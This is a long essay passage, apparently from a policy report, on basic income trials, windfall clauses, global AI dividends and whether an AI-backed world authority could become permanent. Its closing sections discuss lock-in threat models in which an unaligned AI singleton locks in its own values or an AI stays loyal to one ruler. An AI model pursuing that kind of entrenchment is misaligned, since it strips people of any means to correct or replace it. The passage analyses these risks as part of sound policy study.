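In Finland, by contrast, people who received a basic income worked more. The Finnish benefits agency, Kela, picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and replaced their benefit with a basic income of about the same size, which they kept if they found a job. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, which averaged around 72. Part of that gain may be due to stricter rules on unemployment benefit, introduced in January 2018, which affected the comparison group more.

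The Finnish and American results are compatible, because the trials changed different things. The Americans received extra money, so they could afford to work less. The Finns received about as much as before, but they kept more of it if they worked. Under the ordinary rules, someone who took a part-time job at €1,000 a month would lose about €350 in benefit. A basic income on top of existing benefits would have an effect more like the American one, while one that replaced benefits could encourage some people to work.

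Finnish recipients also rated their lives more highly, at 7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for non-recipients. But fewer than a quarter of the people surveyed answered, and recipients were more likely to answer, so the gap may partly reflect who replied.

The German trial, published in 2025, found no fall in working hours, which stayed at about 40 a week. Recipients saved more and felt better than the comparison group. There were only 122 recipients, and they already earned a reasonable income, so the result doesn't contradict the much larger American study.

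### Monthly payments or a lump sum?

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying whole villages in 2018. It covers 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Adults in 44 villages were promised 12 years of monthly payments, those in 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and most of the rest got either nothing or a single payment of $500. As GiveDirectly points out, all three paid groups had received about the same total after two years, so the groups differed mainly in when they were paid and what they expected next.

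Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that villages with a basic income had more businesses, and that those businesses earned more. People worked about as much as before, but moved from wage jobs to working for themselves. Lump sums helped businesses at least as much as payments promised for 12 years, while two-year payments helped noticeably less.

A likely reason is that starting a small business requires a large purchase. Suppose a sewing machine costs $120. Someone with $22.50 a month would have to save for many months, but 12 neighbours can each put $10 a month into a savings club and take turns collecting the $120. People who expect payments for 12 years are safer members of such a club than people whose payments will soon end, so the promise of future money made a difference before most of it had arrived.

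Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than other villagers during the pandemic. However, they lost the extra income from their new businesses, which depended on local customers.

In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly gave about 10,500 poor households one-off payments of roughly $1,000 each. Walker and colleagues (2025) found that infant deaths fell by nearly half, and Egger and colleagues (2022) found that local prices rose by only about 0.1%. The payments were not a basic income, but they show how much money can help very poor people. The Americans in the OpenResearch trial had far more to begin with, which may help explain why their health changed so little.

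### Schemes that pay almost everyone

| Scheme | Began | Who receives it | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend | 1982 | Nearly 600,000 residents | $1,200 in 2026, including energy relief | A fund built from oil revenue |
| Iran's cash transfers | 2010 | At first, nearly the whole population | 455,000 rials a month, worth about $45 at the start | Higher fuel and food prices, and borrowing |
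| The Marshall Islands' Enra | 2025 | 40,714 citizens living in the country | $215.85 for the quarter paid in August 2026 | A trust fund financed largely by the United States |

None of these payments is enough to live on. Iran's came closest, since it was originally worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no general fall in work after it began. Jones and Marinescu (2018) found that Alaska's dividend had not reduced employment either, though more people worked part-time.

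The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of remote atolls, describes its scheme as the world's first national basic income. The scheme was still running in November 2026, according to El Ciudadano's *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (2026). Its effects on people are not yet known. Nematova and Ryu warn in *Beyond Cash* that records of registrations and payments don't show whether families eat better or fewer people emigrate, and that any change could have other causes.

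Taiwan has paid all residents twice without promising further payments. Its government sent each resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (roughly US$300) in 2025. In July 2026, a bill for a third payment was in committee (Prochazka, *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, 2026). Families can't plan around money that depends on a new bill each time, and the Kenyan results suggest they would use the money differently if they could count on it.

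### Finding people and paying them

A universal payment needs a list of everyone entitled to it, and even a small country can take months to compile one. The Marshall Islands had access to the money for its basic income about a year before it managed to start payments, according to Marianas Business Journal. It had enrolled 33,119 people when the first cheques went out in November 2025. Officials then paused registration until January, partly to give new applicants time to gather their documents, according to Marshall Islands Journal's *Enrā week in RMI*.

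By the second payment in March, the list had grown to 40,610, so nearly one in five people on it had missed the first payment. People who lacked papers or lived far from an office probably made up a good part of that group, and they may need the money most.

Only citizens living in the country qualify, so the government also had to remove people from its list. Officials checked the list against immigration records for anyone who had been abroad for more than 90 days. Johnson reports in *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27* that this removed about 410 people, or 1%. The rule exempts students, diplomats and medical patients. Alaska has a similar residence test and makes everyone reapply each year, which keeps its list current, but anyone who misses the deadline loses that year's money.

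Checking where people live is still much easier than checking what they earn. Iran first planned to pay according to income and asked households to report theirs. The answers were unreliable and the income rankings caused resentment, so the government paid nearly everybody. In the Marshall Islands, administration and audits will take $500,000, or about 1.5%, of the $32.5 million approved for the financial year that began in October 2026 (Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution*, 2026).

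Delivering payments can be harder than registering people for them. A quarter of Marshallese people live on outlying islands, many of which have no bank branch. Cheques take 7 to 14 days to reach the remotest communities, and some people have to buy an expensive plane ticket to cash one, according to BTC-ECHO's *Weltweit einmalig*. Banknotes often arrive by ship only once every three months, and banks sometimes run out.

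The Marshall Islands government therefore offers a digital wallet called Lomalo, which it says can deliver a payment in under ten seconds. It makes the payments in a digital bond backed by US Treasury bills. In June 2026 the government announced in *Bank of Guam ® Enables Support for Secured Sovereign Digital Bond USDM1* (2026) that the Bank of Guam would let customers move money between the wallet and their accounts.

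But a digital wallet needs electricity, a phone and a connection, and the outlying islands are short of all three. In *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the IMF doubts that many people will choose it. The slower payment methods have improved as more people have signed up for bank deposits. *Enra payment distributed*, in the Marshall Islands Journal, reports that the August distribution of cheques in a gym in the capital was quick, after long queues at the first three.

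Iran's payments were meant to make up for higher fuel and bread prices. The government put the first ones into people's bank accounts before prices rose, but blocked withdrawals until the day of the increase. People could see the money in advance, which probably made the reform easier to accept.

### What inflation did to the payments

Iran kept its monthly payment at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. An unchanged payment loses 84% of its value in ten years at 20% inflation, a rate Iran has exceeded in most years since 2010. The government later introduced larger payments and stopped paying some richer households. In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, it announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials a person for basic food. The credit was 22 times the original payment in rials, but it was worth only about $7 at the market exchange rate.

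Underfunding contributed to the problem. The government had expected higher energy prices to pay for the transfers, but the price increases brought in too little, so it borrowed to cover the gap. Already short of money for the original payments, it couldn't easily raise them with inflation.

In the Marshall Islands, the payment fell just as prices jumped. The trust fund supplied a fixed $6.6 million a quarter, so when more people registered, each person's payment fell from about $202 to about $160. *Majuro reels from huge power rate increase* (Johnson, 2026) describes how war in the Middle East then pushed petrol to $8.40 a gallon, and how household electricity prices rose by a quarter within weeks. The World Bank added $1.6 million a quarter to bring the payment back to around $200.

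The $32 million available for payments in the new financial year would give 40,714 people about $196 each a quarter, slightly less than the first payment, even though prices have risen for a year. A promise to raise payments with prices would have protected recipients, but would have required someone to find more money in a bad year. Dividing a fixed sum protects the fund, but recipients lose out when prices rise or more people share the money.

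The payments themselves could also raise prices. The IMF expects this effect to be limited in the Marshall Islands, because people will spend most of the money on imports, which shops can order more of. It is more worried about housing, transport and restaurant meals, where supply is harder to increase.

### What happens when budgets tighten

Alaska law sets the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. In 2016 the state was short of oil revenue, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete for funds in the annual budget like other state programs. Politicians have argued over its size ever since.

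Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,600. A state House committee proposed $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove the $3,800 dividend, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Even the $1,500 dividend that replaced it would have cost about $1 billion, or 15% of the state's general-purpose budget.

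Alaska's Senate wanted a $1,000 dividend. Bert Stedman, one of its leaders, said schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people would rather have a school or a large cheque, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The Senate wanted this even though the war had raised oil prices and erased an expected $500 million deficit, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget* (2026). The final payment was a $1,000 dividend plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

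Cutting an equal payment hurts poor people most. A $1,000 cut is 5% of a $20,000 income but 0.5% of a $200,000 income. Alaska has no state income tax, so when money is short its main choices are to cut the dividend, cut services or spend savings. A state with a broad income tax could put more of the burden on people who can afford it.

The IMF warns that a basic income is difficult to scale back, and advises the Marshall Islands to replace Enra, its basic income, with help for the people who need it most. The scheme was due to cost 8.1% of national output in its first year. The IMF is probably right that abolishing such a scheme is hard, since Alaska's dividend has lasted more than 40 years. But Alaska and Iran both made their schemes much smaller without abolishing them.

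Enra has stronger formal protection than either. Each year, the government can withdraw at most 4% of the account's average value over three years, which should stop one generation from spending the whole fund. The agreement with the United States requires equal payments to everyone eligible, and American members of the trust fund's committee have an effective veto. The veto makes it harder for a Marshallese government to raid the fund, but it also prevents the country from deciding on its own how to use the money.

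### A payment on top of wages

Nearly everyone in these trials and schemes lived among people who worked. In Texas and Illinois, 58% of the participants had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research. The $1,000 supplemented their other income, and when the payments ended they could look for more work. After AGI, a basic income might be most people's only income.

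Trials mostly test whether people will work less. That matters a great deal while the economy needs their labour, but if machines did nearly all the work, an hour or two less a week would hardly matter. It would be more useful to know whether people live well when no job is available to them. The trials can't show this, because recipients who stopped working had chosen to and could usually go back to work.

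The money also tended to come from elsewhere. Donors pay for the Kenyan trial, donors and an American government science agency supported the one in Texas and Illinois, and the United States largely financed the Marshallese fund. Recipients therefore got the benefits without paying the taxes a national scheme would need. Most of the trials were also too small to affect prices. Giving a thousand people extra money can't push up rents across Texas and Illinois, but paying every tenant might. The Kenyan trial is a better test of price effects because it paid whole villages, though the villagers could still buy goods made elsewhere.

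Researchers could get closer to the conditions of AGI by studying a town that had lost its main employer and where residents received payments large enough to replace the lost wages for decades. Even there, people who wanted to work could move away and find a job.

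## Would people in other countries share in the gains?

Alaska pays its dividend only to Alaskans, and a national basic income funded by AI would probably go only to that country's residents too. If American companies earned most of the profits from AI and only the American government taxed them, that government could pay every American generously and still leave out about 96% of the world's people. A similar scheme in China would leave out more than 80%.

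OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* (2026). *AI 2040* includes a dividend for people outside America, but a smaller one. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) points out that other governments would need to find their own way of taxing AI profits, and that some would fail.

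### One per cent of everything

The world produces roughly $115 trillion a year and has about 8.2 billion people. Dividing 1% of that output equally would give each person about $140 a year, about half the annual payment in GiveDirectly's 12-year trial in Kenya.

| World output per person | 1% of output | 5% of output | 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | $140 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Twice today's level | $280 | $1,400 | $2,800 |
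| Ten times today's level | $1,400 | $7,000 | $14,000 |

The bottom row is about 78 years away at 3% growth a year, but less than nine at 30%.

A dividend could also start with the people who need it most. If only the poorest tenth of the world received it, 1% of world output would give them $1,400 each a year. Paying them the Kenyan amount would cost about $220 billion, or 0.2% of world output. The world could afford that without AGI, so the harder problem is finding anyone willing to pay.

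### A promise to share extreme profits

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise now to donate part of any enormous profits it made later. Bostrom first suggested the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In a short paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed rates that work like income tax bands:

| Company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that it gives away |
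|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe $488 billion, about a tenth of that profit. Divided among the 10 billion or so people likely to be alive then, that is less than $50 each.

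The amount depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. Suppose AI profits equal 10% of today's world output. If one company earned them all, it would owe enough to pay everyone about $250 a year. If ten companies split them equally, they would together owe only about $13 per person a year, because none would reach the 20% band. The clause would therefore raise the most money when one company had become extremely powerful, but that is also when making it pay would be hardest.

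The promise costs companies little while a windfall looks unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. As a windfall becomes more likely, the promise costs more and companies have less reason to sign. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the proposal has "mostly sat on the shelf", and suggests starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. A $3 fee on data centres drawing 100 gigawatts all year would raise about $2.6 billion, or 32 cents for each person in the world, so it would mainly serve to set a precedent.

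#### Could a court make the company pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be legally binding in the United States, where courts generally enforce promises to charities. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post about English law, argues that a company would usually do better to break the clause, because it might then pay nothing, and if it lost in court it would pay about what it had promised plus legal fees. For example, a company that owed $488 billion and had a 70% chance of losing in court would expect to pay about $342 billion plus its legal costs if it broke the clause.

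The company could also break the promise before the profits arrived, perhaps by selling its technology to a firm that hadn't signed. A judge might then dismiss the lost donations as "remote speculation" and award very little. The post recommends promising shares instead of cash, because a court is more likely to order a company to hand over something the recipients can't buy elsewhere.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money shares in the company and access to AI that could help it in court. But the shares would carry no votes, so the recipients still couldn't control the company.

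### A fund for everyone

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, began designing a Windfall Trust to provide an income floor for everyone, starting with the most vulnerable. In late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, describes how a global fund might hold wealth from AI on behalf of humanity and pay individuals directly. Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably not enough, because companies can hide profits, move them or reinvest them.

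She considers several ways to pay for the fund. It could buy shares, but it would have to choose the right companies before they became too expensive. AI developers could require contributions from customers that replaced many workers, but a developer without this requirement would attract customers from the others. Governments could contribute tax revenue if their voters agreed.

If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need about $29 trillion to give everyone $140 a year. That is nearly half of what all American companies were worth in 2025. A fund that bought AI shares early might need much less to start with if the shares rose enormously in value.

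Yelizarova wants people to have a firm legal claim to a global dividend, like the one members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians have to their tribe's casino revenue. Tribal law protects their payments of $3,000–6,000 twice a year, whereas Alaska's legislature can cut the state's dividend in a bad year. But the Cherokee can also vote out leaders who take their money, and Kenyans couldn't do the same because they have no vote in the country where the AI companies are based.

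The fund would own its shares, so it wouldn't have to rely on a company's promise to donate, but it would still depend on the host country's courts and government. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had an exceptional reason, but the case shows that a government can block foreigners from using property they own.

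The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how a global AI fund should work. About 64% would serve the poorest regions first, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty, and 67% wanted the fund to send cash straight to people. Only 9% preferred to spend the money on government grants or public services, and corruption was the most common worry. The sample was mostly young, urban and online, so the results are weak evidence of what the poorest people want.

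### Shares for countries outside the project

The international AGI project that William MacAskill proposes would reserve 10% of its equity for countries in good standing. Half of that would be split equally between countries and half in proportion to population. If the project's profits were 10% of today's world output and it paid them all out, the reserve would receive 1% of world output, or an average of $140 a person.

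The formula would divide this money unevenly per person. Half would be split equally among 193 countries, giving each about $3 billion. For the Marshall Islands, that is about $73,000 for each citizen living there. India would receive more than $100 billion in total, but only about $73 a person. Governments would get the money, and the plan doesn't guarantee they would pass it on.

The treaty would protect these payments only as long as the members respected it. They could change the rules for good standing, and most recipients would have little or no vote.

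#### Why would the leader keep paying?

A leading state might share its gains because it wanted something in return. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that it could offer benefits to countries that adopt common safety standards, or share them to make losing the AI race less frightening. It could share money, access to AI, or the chips and knowledge needed to build it. Sharing chips and knowledge would give recipients the most independence, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities.

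These motives would favour countries that could cause trouble. A country with nuclear weapons, or one close to building its own AGI, could demand a great deal for its cooperation, while a poor country with no such leverage would have to rely on generosity.

### What could other countries bargain with?

In June 2026, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the prospects of "middle powers" with 80,000 Hours. These are countries, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, that don't build leading AI models but have things AI companies need. The table lists his examples, along with raw materials and markets, and how each kind of leverage might weaken.

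| What a country could offer | Who has it | How it could lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and memory chips | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | The leader learns to make them |
| Advanced factories | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Foreign investors buy them, or the leader builds its own |
| Raw materials | Chile, the Democratic Republic of Congo | Engineers find substitutes |
| Customers | The European Union, India | People who lose their wages buy less |
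| Industrial data | Countries with large manufacturers | AI learns from the leader's own factories |
| Sites and power for data centres | Norway, the Gulf states | The leader builds enough at home |

Leicht recommends that countries offer data centres in return for access to AI. A country might help a company build a one-gigawatt data centre within two years, and the company would promise to sell that country every model it sold in the United States. If the American government later tried to restrict exports, the company would have a reason to lobby against it. He prefers this to a deal with that government, which might add unrelated demands, as it did when it brought up food standards in technology talks with Britain. He expects the arrangement to protect ordinary commercial access but to be much less useful in a security crisis.

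Factories could be valuable for longer because even if an AI designs a better robot, someone has to build it, test it and send back the results. Leicht thinks countries should fit their factories with sensors, train workers to change production quickly and stop foreign investors from buying the best factories cheaply. A German family, for example, might sell a factory for a few billion dollars without realising how much AGI would add to its value.

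Leicht doubts that this would keep the relationship equal. The United States could cut another country off from AI far more easily than that country could retaliate. Better AI would also help Americans replace foreign suppliers. If copying ASML's machines would normally take ten years and AI made the work 20 times as fast, the Netherlands would lose its leverage in six months. He thinks a large enough gap would leave European countries unable to refuse demands for land or military bases, even if their people were richer than today.

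Middle powers could try to build a leading model themselves. Leicht estimates that this would cost a coalition of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan about $500 billion over four years. They could afford that, since it is roughly $160 a person a year. The project would also need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, and the US government could block their sale. The coalition could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment in response, but members on good terms with the United States would be tempted to leave. Leicht expects that the project won't happen, and thinks that even a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to its cost.

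Poorer countries have fewer options. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and when it restricted exports in 2025, the price rose sharply. But car makers can already buy batteries that contain no cobalt, and AI would probably speed up the search for other substitutes.

### Would the benefits spread anyway?

People could gain a lot from AI without receiving any money. Companies want customers everywhere, and a model that can diagnose illness costs little to offer to one more village. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling rapidly. The spread of technology could bring new medicines and better crops to countries that never developed any AI.

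The history of HIV drugs supports part of this case. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000. Indian manufacturers began offering copies for about $350 in 2001, and the price later fell below $100. Many African patients still couldn't afford it, and treatment reached millions of them only after donors began paying. Effective combination treatment had existed since 1996, and a great many people died because it took so long to reach them.

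Rich governments bought most of the early supply of Covid vaccines, and India stopped exports for months when its own cases rose. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. AI software is easier to share because copying it is cheap, but computing power and factory goods could run short as vaccines did.

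Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how generous rich countries might be. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked them to give 0.7% of their national income. In 2024 they gave about $212 billion, or 0.33%. That was about the same share as in 1970, although they had become far richer. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency. Even so, if rich countries' incomes grew tenfold and they kept giving 0.33%, aid would exceed $2 trillion a year, enough to pay the poorest tenth of today's population about $2,600 each.

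But cheap goods and aid would have to make up for lost earnings. South Korea and China grew richer by using low-paid workers to make exports, and Yelizarova warns that automation could bring that kind of factory work back to rich countries. Low wages offer some protection, since a robot that costs $3 an hour would replace a German worker long before it replaced someone who earns $1 an hour. Farming and local services may change slowly for the same reason. Call centres are more exposed, because AI can do their work from anywhere.

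Many families also depend on relatives who work abroad. Migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times as much as governments gave in aid. If a third of those migrants lost their jobs to AI, the money their families lost could exceed all of that year's aid. A family in Ghana might then have a free AI doctor and still struggle to buy food, because a cousin in London could no longer send money.

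## Would a single world authority last, and would it be good?

If people in poor countries had to rely on the generosity of whoever led in AI, their prospects would depend on how long that leader stayed in power and what made it behave well. Every government that expected to last forever has so far fallen or changed, but a world authority with advanced AI might be the first exception.

### Why totalitarian governments fell

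In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian world government could become permanent. Totalitarian governments use terror, propaganda and control of the economy to change how people think and behave. By Caplan's count, they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't stay totalitarian for long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and China's leaders dropped most of Mao's policies soon after his death in 1976.

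Caplan thinks the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist governments could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and it took foreign armies to remove him. Economic failure did not bring down Stalin or Mao, who ruled very securely while millions of their people starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng let private farming return, and Gorbachev began reforms that he couldn't control.

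These successors had lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A dictator could prevent this by sealing the borders, but an isolated country can't borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no richer or freer countries to see and no neighbours to overthrow it, so it could survive even if it let its economy stagnate.

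Caplan admits that his evidence is thin, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as one case. North Korea also doesn't fit his theory very well. Its rulers have passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, despite bordering a far richer South Korea. This suggests that a regime can sometimes solve the succession problem without AI or a world government.

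### What AI could change

| What ended or softened past regimes | Example | What AI might change | Does this need aligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor who lost faith | Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev | AI keeps following the founder's instructions, or better medicine keeps the founder alive | The AI must stay loyal; the medicine only has to work |
| Rebellion, or soldiers who stopped obeying | Romania in 1989 | Machines watch the population and replace soldiers | Yes, at least well enough to obey orders |
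| Foreign rivals | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A decisive lead lets one power subdue the others | Yes, if AI does the subduing |
| Economic failure | Soviet decline relative to the West | AI runs the economy without free or willing workers | Yes, for as long as people depend on it |

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make much difference, because totalitarian rulers could already control the public. He worried more that brain scans or genetic selection might one day keep out of the ruling party sceptics who would otherwise hide their doubts until they reached the top. AI offers rulers a simpler way to avoid such sceptics, since a ruler whose machines did the work of officials would need very few people in the party.

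A ruler might also avoid the succession problem by living indefinitely. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Bostrom and colleagues suggest people could plausibly escape biological ageing soon after superintelligence arrives.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a political order permanent. The institution in charge would need a record of its founders' goals that doesn't decay, AI that could work out what those goals required in new situations, and enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. According to the paper, an institution with all three could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

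The first step, preserving the text of a founding document, is easier than it sounds. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, a single copy lasts about 100 years on average. If guardians keep five copies, compare them annually and correct any error by majority vote, the text lasts about 100,000 years. With 15 copies, it lasts more than a trillion years. These figures assume that damage strikes each copy separately, so the method does not protect against a rebel who could change all the copies at once.

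The other two steps depend heavily on alignment. An AI can guard the founders' goals only if its developers gave it those goals and it keeps them as it improves. If each upgrade had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently changing the goals, they would survive 1,000 upgrades only 37% of the time. The institution could keep old versions of the AI to check new ones, but the old versions might not understand a much more capable successor. If alignment failed, people still might not be free. *What is lock-in* takes a definition from Riedel in which lock-in happens when an AGI singleton has values that don't change, and those values could be the AI's own.

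Finnveden and colleagues show that lock-in might be technically possible, but not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled in much of the reasoning, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

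### How likely is permanent tyranny?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that, to last, a totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. The article ranks this risk below the most urgent problems because it would require several unlikely steps. But the steps are not independent, because a superintelligence loyal to one ruler might help with all of them.

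Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He would lower that to 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained.

These estimates don't fit together well, because Caplan also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, and a world with a single country has a 25% risk, the overall risk should be more than 12.5%. The estimates could be consistent if he expects a loose world government that leaves separate countries in place.

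Caplan also gives little weight to AI in his figures. Bostrom suggested to him that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would let rivals copy the breakthrough before that could happen. The short lag between American and Chinese models supports his view so far, but during an intelligence explosion even a lead of a few months might be enough.

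### The case for a single authority

The medieval poet Dante wanted a world monarch because two equal rulers need someone above them to settle their disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) also reports his argument that a monarch who possessed everything would desire nothing more. But a ruler who owns everything can still fear losing it, and that fear explains much of Stalin's terror.

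In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought a world government was unnecessary. He argued that people without a state live in misery, but that states without a common ruler can still protect their citizens' work and trade. Nuclear weapons weaken his argument because a government can no longer be sure of protecting its citizens from a major war. A world authority that controlled all heavy weapons could prevent such a war between states.

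A world government might not prevent war altogether. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 took place inside one empire, China, and probably killed at least 20 million people, comparable to the toll of the First World War. Regions might fight for control of a world government or for independence from it. AI could prevent civil wars by making rebellion hopeless, but that would remove the last way to resist a bad government.

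#### Dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have banned such common materials, and a few people would have wanted to destroy cities.

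Bostrom argues that if there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, civilisation will probably not survive while governments have only a limited ability to stop individuals from using it and to cooperate with one another. He doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists. Protection would require very thorough policing in every country. To illustrate what that could take, he describes a device that everyone might wear, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor.

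Ordinary policing would not be enough, as some invented numbers show. If 100 million people could build a doomsday device and one in ten million of them tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Police who stopped 99% of these attempts would still miss one every ten years on average. To miss only one every thousand years, they would have to stop 99.99%. A single country that refused to take part could ruin the effort.

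Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could make such cheap weapons possible, perhaps using biotechnology or nanotechnology. They suggest that one actor with a decisive strategic advantage could help by using it to stabilise the world when necessary. That actor might centralise control of the dangerous technology, or monitor it closely enough to intercept anyone about to use it. It could do either without running schools and courts or collecting taxes everywhere.

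The argument is strongest when weapons are cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against. If AI also produced fast vaccines and good air filters, societies might survive attacks without monitoring everyone. Countries can also run joint inspections without forming a world government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although the scarcity of bomb material has made this easier.

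#### Competition and space

Competition can make everyone worse off even without a war. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, a country that protects its digital workers could lose business to countries that exploit theirs. A single world authority could set the same minimum protections everywhere.

A single world authority could also settle claims to space before anyone fought over them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, but it created no court or police force to stop a country that did. This mattered little when countries could only land a few people on the Moon, but it would be a large problem if self-copying machines could occupy the solar system.

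### The case against

Immanuel Kant thought a world republic was the rational ideal, but in practice he preferred a league of free states. He feared that if one power absorbed the rest, it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. But he also criticised the existing order for its "extreme injustices, crippling poverty, and inequalities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

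Scholars disagree about what worried Kant. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang says Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. Fang thinks Kant feared the world state itself, for two reasons. First, a ruler with foreign rivals has to leave people enough freedom for industry and trade, and that freedom also lets them learn and argue about politics. A world ruler, without rivals, wouldn't need to allow it. Second, the affairs of a world state would be so remote from daily life that most people would stop discussing them. On either reading, Kant's objection would apply to an American authority that imposed itself through AI.

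AI would weaken Fang's first reason if machines produced the wealth and weapons, because rulers would no longer need free citizens to keep up with foreign rivals. Separate countries would still give people somewhere to flee and other governments to compare with their own, but competition between countries would do much less to make rulers respect their citizens.

Kant also defined a despotic state as one where the same people make the laws and carry them out, because they can then treat their private wishes as public law. The board of an AGI project would fit this definition if it both wrote the AI's instructions and relied on the AI to enforce them, even if its members were kind. An AI that refused unlawful orders would come closer to the independent executive that Kant wanted.

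#### One mistake everywhere

Competition between governments also shows people which policies work, and Caplan adds that it pushes governments to treat people well to keep them and their money from leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* calls leaving "voting with your feet" and points out that nobody could escape a world government this way. It also argues that voters would know even less about a world government than they do about national ones.

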